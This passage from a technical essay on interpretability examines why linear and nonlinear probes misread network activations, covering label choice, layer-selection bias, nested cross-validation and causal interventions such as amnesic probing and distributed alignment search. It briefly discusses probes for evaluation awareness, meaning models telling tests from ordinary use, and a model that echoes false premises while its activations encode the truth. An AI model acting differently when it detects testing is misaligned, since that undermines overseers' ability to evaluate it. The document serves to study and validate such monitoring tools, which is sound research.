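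Noël found that a classifier using only word counts separated the test prompts in the scoring data from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests. A probe that responds to the format of a question would therefore score well on this data. If such a probe labels a casual quiz question as a test, the error more likely comes from its training prompts and scoring data than from the model's state.

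### Labels from the truth or from the network

Suppose that the later layers, rather than the probe, add the marker and the ending with equal weight. For "waltzes" they get the same −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 as before and process the word as a verb. A linear probe trained on enough varied examples with correct part-of-speech labels learns to give the ending no weight, so it scores the word −0.5 and outputs "noun". The probe's reading is now correct, but it hides the network's error.

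This happens because training a probe on the truth rewards it for undoing any systematic error in how the network encodes or reads a property, as the probe did with the flip in the prism-glasses example. The only errors a probe cannot correct this way are those that leave no trace in the activation.

A researcher can instead train the probe on the network's own answers. For an instruction-following model, the researcher can ask whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb in the sentence and use the reply as the label. A probe trained this way would learn to weight the marker and the ending equally, as the later layers do, and would output "verb". It would then make the same mistakes about the truth as the network, and any difference between its output and the network's answer would be the probe's own error.

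| Probe trained on | Output at "waltzes" | Compared with the truth | Compared with the network's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parts of speech | Noun | Right | Differs |
| The network's answers | Verb | Wrong | Matches |

Labels taken from the network's answers have several weaknesses. If the network is right 97% of the time, these labels differ from the correct ones on only 300 words in 10,000, so probes trained on the two sets may be almost the same unless the researcher adds many examples that the network gets wrong. An answer also reflects everything that happens after the probed layer. The model that answered YES to every question about validity would give every item the same useless label, although its output scores ranked the items well. A probe on an early layer might also learn to predict errors that arise only in later layers, which would make the early state look wrong when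 it wasn't.

Other studies use labels that combine the two. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let a model answer a question freely, compared its answer with the correct one, and trained a probe to predict whether the model had been right. They report that a probe can identify the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model consistently gives a wrong one. However, the probes learned from correctness labels, so they may use information in a way that the model itself doesn't.

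### Black and white, or mine and theirs

A probe can also be trained on accurate labels for the wrong property. A well-known example comes from a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture discs by flipping their colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict a legal next move from lists of earlier moves, such as F5 or D6, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

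Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear form.

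Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the probe linear and changed the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their best accuracies at any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
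| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe can't read a disc's colour from the two-number code because the colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so neither fact alone is enough to tell its colour. The probe could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. If it got all of those right and guessed the colour of the others, it would score about 76%, close to what both groups found.

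Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task because the same network predicts both players' moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. The accuracy of its linear probes for those labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

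A wrong reading from the original linear probe, such as "white" for a black disc at D3, is therefore weak evidence about what the network represents. Adding a hidden layer to the probe or changing its labels would correct the reading, but the two fixes imply different causes. A probe with a hidden layer has to combine ownership with whose turn it is to get the disc's colour, a calculation the network may never make. The linear probe trained on ownership labels does not need that step.

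High accuracy on the new labels doesn't prove that the network uses them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) raises the possibility that a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn Othello's rules from its training labels and work out the board itself. A linear probe is much less able to do that, because the board is not a linear function of the moves. Nanda and colleagues also added the probe's directions to the activations to change who owned a disc, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 wrong predictions for the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. This is good evidence that "mine" and "yours" are close to the properties the network uses.

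For "waltzes", the corresponding experiment is to train two equally simple probes, one on the label "verb" and the other on "possible verb". If the second is much more accurate, the first probe's error at "waltzes" may come from its label. The comparison needs many ambiguous words.

### Reading too early, too late or at the wrong word

In the Othello network, a probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. Whether a square is empty depends on all the earlier moves, but the activation at a move's position initially contains only that move. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% immediately after it. A wrong reading from before that step would show only that the network had not yet gathered information from the earlier moves.

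Later layers can also make a property harder to read. The error rate of Li and colleagues' probes with a hidden layer fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth and last. One likely reason is that the last layer prepares the prediction of the next move, which doesn't require the whole board to be readable. A probe on the last layer could therefore be wrong about the board even if the network represented it correctly one layer earlier.

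A network can work things out in a different order for different inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. If a probe misreads the board at that earlier layer, this isn't good evidence that the network was wrong about anything its prediction depended on.

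The information may also sit at another token. Orgad and colleagues tested linear probes at several positions in answers from four language models. For example, a model might answer a question about Connecticut with a long sentence containing "Hartford". They defined the exact answer tokens as the ones whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, which here means "Hartford", and had a language model find them. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right, for Mistral-7B-Instruct, was:

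| Position of the probe | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Pronouns (Winobias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote its answer, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, near the end. Orgad and colleagues distrusted the end of the question as a place to judge whether the answer is right, because the model has not written its answer yet, and if two answers are sampled from the same state, one may be right and the other wrong.

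The best token position to probe can differ between models on the same task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probes the last token of the prompt in six models. In five of them, the probe separates tests from ordinary use best in the middle or late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it works only in the first few layers and is near chance after that, so the study also reports an average over all the prompt's tokens. Anyone who used only the last token could have mistaken the probe's failure for the model's inability to make the distinction.

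The direction of reading also matters for "waltzes". BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its state at "waltzes" can reflect "across the room". A left-to-right model has only "John danced" as context when it reaches "waltzes". Its state there may reasonably be ambiguous between noun and verb, and the model may resolve the ambiguity at a later word.

### Choosing a layer without flattering the probe

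Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and compare the scores, a method called a layer sweep. A sweep can show where a property becomes readable. But if a researcher uses the test data to pick the best layer and then reports that layer's score on the same data, the score will tend to be too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck.

If the probes at twelve layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is scored on 400 test examples, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The best of twelve independent scores is, on average, about 1.63 standard errors above the true value, so a researcher who reports the best layer's score would expect to report about 83%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the actual overestimate is smaller.

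Choosing the best layer inflates a probe's score more when the signal is weak. Noël examined published evaluation-awareness scores, defined as the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. The test randomly reversed the sign of each prompt pair's contribution to the direction, which made the direction meaningless, and again took the best layer. These meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores for four Qwen models. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, but the meaningless directions scored 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

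Which layer is best can be as uncertain as its score. When Noël resampled the scoring items for models in the study that had published these scores, the best layer moved across 26% of the network's depth for the median model and 83% for the least stable one. Many layers scored almost equally well, so small changes in the data could change which one ranked first.

Keeping the choice separate from the score removes the bias. With plenty of data, the researcher fits probes on a training set, chooses the layer on a validation set and uses the test set once, at the end. Orgad and colleagues chose a layer for each token position on validation data in this way. With less data, researchers can use nested selection:

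1. Divide the labelled examples into five parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, compare layers by cross-validation and choose one. Choose the token position and fitting settings here too.
3. Refit the probe at the chosen layer on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, then average the five scores.

The average across the five rounds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. If the rounds choose very different layers, the best layer can't be identified from the data. Related texts should stay in the same part of the data, as in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, which keeps each restaurant review together with its edited versions.

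Nested selection also protects single readings from errors introduced by searching across layers. Suppose each of twelve layers has a probe that misreads a particular kind of word 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them outputs "verb" for "waltzes" would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, even if every layer represented the word correctly. A researcher who searched the layers for a "verb" reading could therefore find apparent support for a misrepresentation in most sentences. Researchers should choose the layer before probing the "waltzes" sentence, and without using that sentence to make the choice.

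### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can find out which of these faults produced a wrong reading by changing one choice at a time and reading the same word again. Changing several at once, such as adding a hidden layer and moving to another token, might correct the reading without showing which change mattered.

| Suspected fault | What to change | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
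| Correlated training data | Train on words whose ending is unrelated to their part of speech, or only on words ending in "-es" | "Waltzes" changes from "verb" to "noun" |
| Wording of the prompts | Rebuild the direction from several wordings | The reading depends on the wording |
| Wrong target property | Relabel the same words with a neighbouring property, such as "possible verb", and keep the probe equally simple | The new probe is clearly more accurate, especially on ambiguous words |
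| True labels hiding an error | Train the same probe on the network's own answers | The first probe outputs "noun" and the second "verb" |
| Wrong layer | Train the same kind of probe on the layers before and after | A more accurate layer gives "noun" |
| Wrong position | Train the same kind of probe on other tokens | A more accurate position gives "noun" |
| Layer chosen to fit the case | Choose the layer by nested selection, without the "waltzes" sentence | The chosen layer gives a different reading |

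Each comparison needs a baseline, so the researcher should first refit the original probe with different seeds and data splits, as Barez and colleagues recommend. If the probe's label for "waltzes" switches between "noun" and "verb" in four refits out of ten, a single switch after relabelling is not informative. Comparing probabilities is also better than comparing labels, because a move from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, while a much larger move from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

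## Intervening on the network, and when the test inherits the probe's fault

The checks described so far change the probe but not the network. They can show that a reading of "waltzes" depends on the probe's capacity, training data or layer. But two good probes can give the same reading from a part of the activation that has no effect on BERT's verdict. To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers edit it while the network is running and see whether the output changes. If they edit along a probe's direction, though, a fault in the probe can also spoil the test.

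### Information the network never uses

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. In between, it calculates three hidden numbers:

| Hidden number | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | i + j | 0 |
| Second | i + j + k | 1 |
| Third | k | 0 |

For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden numbers are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe perfectly recovers i + j from the first hidden number and k from the third. The output depends only on the second hidden number, although the probe's results suggest that the network adds two digits and then adds the third to their sum.

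An intervention exposes the mistake. The first hidden number is 9 on the input 4, 5, 6 and 3 on the input 1, 2, 3. A researcher can replace the 3 with the 9 while the network processes 1, 2, 3. If the network added in two steps, it would output 9 + 3 = 12, but it still outputs 6.

If a fault made the first hidden number 4 instead of 3 for the input 1, 2, 3, a probe would output 4, which is the wrong value for i + j. The probe would have read the state accurately, and the error would be in the state itself, yet the network would still output 6. On accounts of representation that require the network to use the state, this is not misrepresentation, because no later calculation depends on the number and correcting it would not change the output.

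### Four ways to edit an activation

Researchers have several ways of choosing what to change and what to change it to. Erasing a property is the simplest to interpret. Elazar and colleagues called their version amnesic probing, because it makes the network "forget" a property and measures how much worse it does without it. For part of speech, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict part of speech from the activations at one layer.
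2. Remove each activation's component along the classifier's direction, h′ = h − (h · v)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a linear classifier does no better than guessing.
4. Run the later layers on the edited activations and compare the outputs with the originals.

If BERT's grammar judgements get worse, it was using something that the edit removed.

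Instead of erasing the property, a researcher can move the state towards a chosen value by adding a multiple of the probe's direction, h′ = h + αv. A larger α moves it further, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, trained a probe to read relations that a text describes, such as who is whose mother. Their probe gives each kind of relation a direction in a smaller space, and they mapped those directions back into the activations of the language model Llama3-8B. Adding them shifted the probability of the model correctly answering a question about the relations, most strongly in the middle layers. For nonlinear probes, researchers can change the activation in small steps until the probe outputs the desired value, while limiting the total change.

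An interchange intervention takes the new value from another input. To test "waltzes", a researcher could run BERT on "John danced minuets across the room", store the activation at "minuets", and put it in place of the activation at "waltzes" in the original sentence. If BERT then accepts the sentence, something in the replaced activation contributed to the rejection. But copying the whole activation also changes which word BERT has at that position, so researchers often copy only the component along one direction:

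h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

The base is the input being edited and the source is the input that supplies the new value.

Geiger and colleagues trained a version of BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". They then swapped whole activations and compared each result with the answer that a hand-written algorithm gives after the corresponding change. Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at almost every location the researchers tested, and subtracting control accuracy made no qualitative difference. But the swaps showed that this information affected the answer at only a few locations. The best was in the fourth layer, at the position of an adjective. The swaps used only examples that BERT had classified correctly, so the results help locate the state but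 don't show whether it was wrong in any particular failure.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, also swaps one component, but it learns the direction from the results of the swaps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and position, and state what a successful swap should do. For example, copying a birth year from one person to another should make the model give the second person the first person's decade of birth.
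2. Start with a random direction, swap the component along it for many pairs of inputs, and measure how far the outputs are from the predicted ones.
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce that distance, and repeat.
4. Test the final direction on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

DAS doesn't need a probe. The researcher's labels enter only through the predicted outputs.

### How a failed edit can mislead

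An edit can inherit a probe's fault, for example with the earlier probe that gave equal weight to a verb marker and the ending "-es". Suppose BERT's later layers use only the marker.

One training word was a strongly marked verb without the ending, with a marker of 3 and an ending of −1. Erasing the probe's direction changes these values to 2 and −2. The probe's score is now zero, so the probe can no longer classify the word. But the marker is still 2, so the later layers still treat the word as a verb. BERT's output would hardly change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use part of speech.

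A second round of erasure would remove the marker, but it would also remove the ending. A new classifier, trained on the edited activations, would find the direction that remains, and removing it would leave (0, 0). If BERT's judgements then got worse, the researcher couldn't tell which loss was responsible.

Harding's correct intervention can have the same problem, even though it uses many probes. If they all learned to rely on the ending, an edit that changes the ending could move them all towards "noun" without correcting the marker. BERT would still reject the sentence, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the state was not at fault.

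An edit along a good direction can also fail to change the output because the network doesn't use the state, or because another component compensates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points to earlier evidence that some components of language models are normally inactive on a task but take over when an edit disrupts another component. The output then stays the same even though the network was using the original state.

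Taking the new value from another input avoids some of these problems, but the source's state may itself be wrong. BERT may accept "John danced minuets across the room" even if its state at "minuets" marks the word as a verb, since a network can give the right output for other reasons. Copying that state into the "waltzes" sentence would then correct nothing. If one source in ten has a wrong state, a single failed swap is weak evidence. Wrong source states would be unlikely to explain twenty failed swaps with unrelated sources, although sources with similar wording may share an error.

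| Why the edit failed | Further test | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's direction is wrong | Fit a direction with DAS at the same layer and position | The DAS direction changes the output as predicted on new inputs |
| The network doesn't use this state | Run DAS here and at other layers and positions | Nothing works here, but something works elsewhere |
| A backup takes over | Edit several layers or components together | Only the combined edit changes the output |
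| The source's state was wrong | Repeat the swap with many sources | Some sources change the output and others don't |

DAS can also fail, for instance when it has too few examples or the property takes more than one direction to represent, so its failures are weaker evidence than its successes.

Once a direction has proved reliable on other words, the researcher can use the suspect state as the source instead. If copying its component along that direction from "waltzes" into the "minuets" sentence makes BERT reject a sentence that it normally accepts, the "waltzes" state carries something that the later layers treat as a verb. This test examines the suspect activation itself and doesn't need a correct state from another sentence.

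### A probe that reads well and points the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a case in which they could identify the probe as the cause of failed edits. They compared three ways of finding a direction for the same numerical property in the same activations. Two were linear probes fitted to predict the property, one with ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises the squared prediction error, and the other with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared weights. The third was DAS. For each, they measured an intervention loss, the average squared distance between the network's output after an edit and the output that the edited value implies. A lower loss means greater intervention faithfulness.

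Their explanation starts with the directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of being uncorrelated. These are called principal components. In these coordinates, fitting the probe splits into a separate problem for each direction, which is to choose the weight w that minimises

Σ(w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Here zⱼ is example j's coordinate along the direction, and fⱼ is its value of the property, both measured from their averages. Setting the derivative to zero gives

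w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the property, σ² is the variance of the coordinate, and n is the number of examples. For OLS, λ is zero. The weight is then the covariance divided by the variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

For example, suppose that there are 8,000 examples and a property with variance 1. The network uses one direction and ignores another, much quieter one:

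| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the property | OLS weight | Ridge weight (λ = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Quiet and unused | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The quiet direction's covariance is about as large as chance alone would produce, since the standard error is 0.01 × 1/√8000, or about 0.00011. Yet OLS gives the quiet direction four times as much weight as the direction that matters.

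This hardly affects the probe's readings. On a typical input, the quiet coordinate is about 0.01 from its average and changes the reading by 0.01, while the used coordinate changes it by about 0.5. But an edit follows the probe's direction, and the OLS probe points mostly along the quiet coordinate. Swapping the component along the OLS direction would move the used coordinate only about 6% of the way from the base's value to the source's, compared with more than 99% for the ridge direction. A real activation can have thousands of quiet directions, which together can dominate the OLS probe.

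Emneby and colleagues tested this in two settings. One was a small transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states, three in this case, and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Researchers can calculate exactly both these probabilities and the correct prediction for any set of them. The probes learned to read the probabilities from the transformer's activations. The team then moved the activations towards chosen values and checked the transformer's predictions.

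The other setting used the language model Llama-2-7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes read each person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of their name. The researchers then swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people's activations and had the model complete "was born in 19". They compared the model's expected decade, a number from 0 to 9, with the true decade of the person whose component had been swapped in.

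| Setting | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov model | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
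| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, the OLS probe had the lowest probe loss and by far the highest intervention loss. On Llama, its 13.7 was the same as the loss from making no edit at all. It was also nearly at right angles to the DAS direction, which is what one would expect of two unrelated directions. (For the hidden Markov model, which needs two directions, the angle is the larger of two between planes.)

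The ridge penalty was the one, out of about a dozen, whose probe had the lowest intervention loss. The fitting still used only the birth years or probabilities, with no information about the effects of edits, so the chosen direction's closeness to the one DAS found is notable. Ridge regression also wasn't simply picking whatever varied most, since on Llama the best ridge direction put little weight on the strongest component, which had a variance of 25,570.

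#### Why the probe gets the blame

A failed edit normally leaves open whether the network uses the state at all. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions in Llama-2-7B that change its answers about birth years, so Emneby and colleagues chose that setting. Their DAS and ridge directions roughly halved the intervention loss at the same layer, position and prompts where the OLS direction failed. The DAS and ridge directions would have failed too if Llama didn't use the state there or if a backup had hidden the effect of any edit, so the fault lies with the OLS direction.

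A researcher without a working direction for comparison would have had good reason to conclude that Llama doesn't use what it encodes, because the OLS probe read the years most accurately but intervening with it failed to change the answers.

If the OLS probe spread its weight over many components, some combination of them might still affect the output. To check, the researchers ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest OLS weights and found no direction that worked. Those components held just 34.8% of the squared weight on Llama, so the search was incomplete. On the hidden Markov model, a similar search covered more than 99.9% of the squared weight and also found nothing.

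#### What a held-out test would have caught

The main probes were fitted and scored on the same data, which favours OLS because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a good deal of noise in 8,000 examples. In a separate check, the researchers trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. On Llama, the OLS loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Choosing between the probes by held-out loss would therefore have favoured ridge.

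It wouldn't have done so on the hidden Markov model, where the OLS probe's edits had almost no effect even though its held-out loss was 0.00043, about a tenth of the ridge probe's. The covariance along the quiet directions persisted on new sequences, although the network didn't use it. Emneby and colleagues don't establish where that covariance comes from.

The experiment has no held-out intervention losses, so the figures for DAS and the chosen ridge probe may be somewhat too low. Even for DAS, a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 decades. Part of that error could come from Llama's own mistakes, because the target was the source person's true decade. If Llama had the wrong birth year for the source, a perfect swap would carry over the wrong year and count as a failure.

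The theory covers probes that predict numbers, while most probes are classifiers, and the language-model results come from one model. Regularisation removes one known way of getting a bad direction, but it doesn't guarantee a useful one. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one that produces the most faithful edits. As with the choice of layer, the disputed word should play no part in choosing the penalty.

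### Checking that an edit did its job

Another approach is to measure the edit before looking at the output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained a separate set of probes, called validation probes, to judge edits made with other probes. They scored each edit on two qualities:

- **Completeness** measures how fully the edit changed the target property. If an edit is meant to make a state plural and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8.
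- **Selectivity** measures how well the edit left other properties alone. This is a different quantity from the selectivity of control tasks, so the rest of this section calls it the side-effect score. A score of 1 means no side effects.

For a property with two values, the side-effect score is 1 minus the ratio of the change in probability to the largest possible change. If the edit moves the probability of another property from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and the side-effect score, here about 0.73. An edit that does nothing has a perfect side-effect score, but its completeness is close to zero, so its reliability is too.

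Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. BERT had to prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular, even though the nearby noun "keys" is plural. They edited BERT's representation of the subject's number and aimed to leave its representation of the nearby noun's number unchanged. They trained the validation probes on different sentences from those used for the editing probes, and on data in which the two numbers were unrelated. This guards against validation probes that use the number of "keys" as a cue to the number of "boy".

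No editing method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later layers. At every layer, edits that set a new value were more complete and more reliable than erasure. This suggests that a failed attempt to set a new value is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the feature than a failed erasure is.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives one reason erasure may fall short. Elazar and colleagues found that, after linear erasure at an early layer, probes could often recover the property from a later one. The paper also notes that more powerful edits may cause more collateral damage, as the second round of erasure did in the example of the marker and the ending.

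Validation probes are still probes, so they don't completely remove the circularity. If an editing probe and a validation probe both follow a direction that the network doesn't use, the edit will look complete. Training them on different examples helps when the fault comes from sampling noise, as it mostly seems to on Llama. On the hidden Markov model, where the misleading covariance also appeared in new data, two OLS probes could well share the fault. We therefore still need evidence from the network's outputs. Canby and colleagues found that the more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, which would be surprising if the validation probes were tracking something irrelevant.

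### Edits that work for the wrong reason

A successful edit can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a component between two inputs can change the output as expected even though the network doesn't normally use that component. It happens when the direction combines two others:

- **A disconnected direction** differs between the two inputs, but no later layer can read it.
- **A dormant direction** can change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

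Suppose that the disconnected coordinate is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and that the dormant coordinate is 0 for both. The later layers ignore the first coordinate but would accept any sentence in which the second was 1. The activation at "minuets" is (1, 0) and the one at "waltzes" is (−1, 0). Swapping the component along the combined direction, (1, 1)/√2, works out as follows:

1. The component is 1/√2 at "minuets" and −1/√2 at "waltzes", a difference of √2.
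2. The edit adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the activation at "waltzes".
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

BERT now accepts the sentence because the edit switched on a pathway that was inactive in both sentences. The later layers never use the noun-or-verb coordinate. Without knowing this, the researcher would conclude that the state at "waltzes" had marked a verb and that correcting it solved the problem, and the error would still be unexplained.

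When researchers know which directions the later layers can't read, they can check for this by removing the unreadable part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the example, only the dormant coordinate would remain, and it is 0 in both sentences, so the swap would do nothing. A direction that the network uses should keep its effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction with DAS in a language model completing sentences with the right person's name. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in a component that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They also found the illusion in factual recall. But they don't reject DAS. On the same name task, they found a direction that held up in further tests of how the model uses it, and they argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than swaps inside feed-forward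 layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

If the reply is right, a successful edit can't be dismissed just because it meets the definition. But as the arithmetic shows, an edit can still work through a dormant pathway, so a changed output isn't enough reason to accept one. Emneby and colleagues say that they limited this risk by copying only values that actually occurred in the source. That doesn't rule it out, because the value copied from "minuets" in the example also occurred naturally. It is more reassuring that they worked in the residual stream.

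#### When the alignment can be nonlinear

DAS normally rotates the activation space and then looks for linear directions. If the network stores a property in a nonlinear form, DAS may fail for the same reason a linear probe fails on the two-number code. Allowing a nonlinear translation between the activations and the property would fix this, and there is some reason to try it because nonlinear edits are more reliable in BERT's early and middle layers.

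But the 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that if the translation is unrestricted, every swap could give the predicted result, whether the algorithm puts the error in the state or in the later layers.

This is the problem of probe capacity again, and the idea behind control tasks can help here too. The researcher could fit the same kind of translation to an algorithm that the network is very unlikely to use. If that algorithm does about as well as the proposed one on held-out inputs, the proposed algorithm's success is weak evidence that the network uses it.

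### Accurate probes with no effect on the output

Several 2026 studies report probes that read a property well but whose directions have little or no effect on the network's output. These studies don't all support the conclusion that the network ignores the property.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. They asked questions that took a falsehood for granted, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. On 25 prompts, the model went along with the falsehood even though a method for translating its activations into words ranked the true answer among the top ten candidates in layers 19 to 29. The researchers then deleted various directions in those layers while the model wrote its answer, and counted how often it gave the correct fact:

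| Direction deleted | Correct answers restored, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The false name | 11 |
| The true name | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 0 |
| A random direction | 0 |
| A linear probe's direction | 0 |

The probe had learned to tell true premises from false ones, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Its best accuracy was 77%, at layer 10. Deleting the probe's direction changed the model's answer in only 3 of the 25 cases. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a property doesn't imply control over what the model writes.

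The general point is right, but this test is a weak example of it. The researchers made the edit in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%, rather than at layer 10, where it was most accurate. The edit also deleted information about whether the premise was false. If Minerva uses that information to resist falsehoods, deleting it should make the model accept more of them, but it had already accepted all 25. A better test would delete the direction on prompts where the model had corrected the falsehood and check whether it stopped doing so. Deleting the false name is a different kind of edit because it removes the wrong answer itself.

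At layer 10, the probe flagged 4 of 20 true premises as false. Since the edits don't show that Minerva uses the probe's direction, these errors aren't evidence that it took the premises to be false.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether models trained on both images and text use image-related states when they reason about space from text alone. For each model, they found an axis separating text states from image states, removed it, and compared how much this hurt performance on spatial tasks and on logic tasks.

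BAGEL, one of these models, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe restricted to the axis reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above random directions, but removing the axis damaged spatial tasks no more than logic tasks. The researchers point out that a null result for one direction can't distinguish absent information from information spread over many directions. They therefore removed sets of up to 32 directions, which damaged logic tasks at least as much as spatial ones at every size. They conclude that the spatial information is present but mixed with more general abilities. This leaves no edit that affects only spatial information, so a single spatial reading from this pathway can't be cleanly tested this way.

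Another model, Emu3, seems to have the kind of redundancy that can make an edit fail. Removing the axis from its early layers or from its late layers caused very similar patterns of damage across tasks (correlation 0.97). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model holds redundant copies of the spatial information.

For Chameleon-30B, the fault was in the estimated axis. The researchers first estimated it from the model's table of token vectors and from artificial sequences of image tokens. They tried 19 combinations of layers and edit strengths and found no selective effect on spatial tasks. They then re-estimated the axis from real images passed through the model's own image-processing steps. The cosine between the old and new axes was only about 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the new axis in the middle layers hurt performance on spatial tasks by 33.2 percentage points more than on logic tasks. If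 the researchers had stopped after the first 19 attempts, they would have explained their consistent null results wrongly.

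## Comparing the probe's errors with the network's behaviour and with known states

Researchers can compare the probe's error with the network's behaviour on the same input, without editing activations. If the state at "waltzes" marks a verb, BERT should reject "John danced waltzes across the room". If BERT accepts the sentence, the probe is more likely to have misread the state.

In a few settings, researchers also know what an activation should contain. They can then measure the probe's error and check whether it is large enough to explain the wrong reading.

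### How much one answer can show

The network's answer shifts the odds between a wrong state and a probe that misread a correct one. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the answer = odds before × Pr(answer | state at fault) / Pr(answer | probe at fault)

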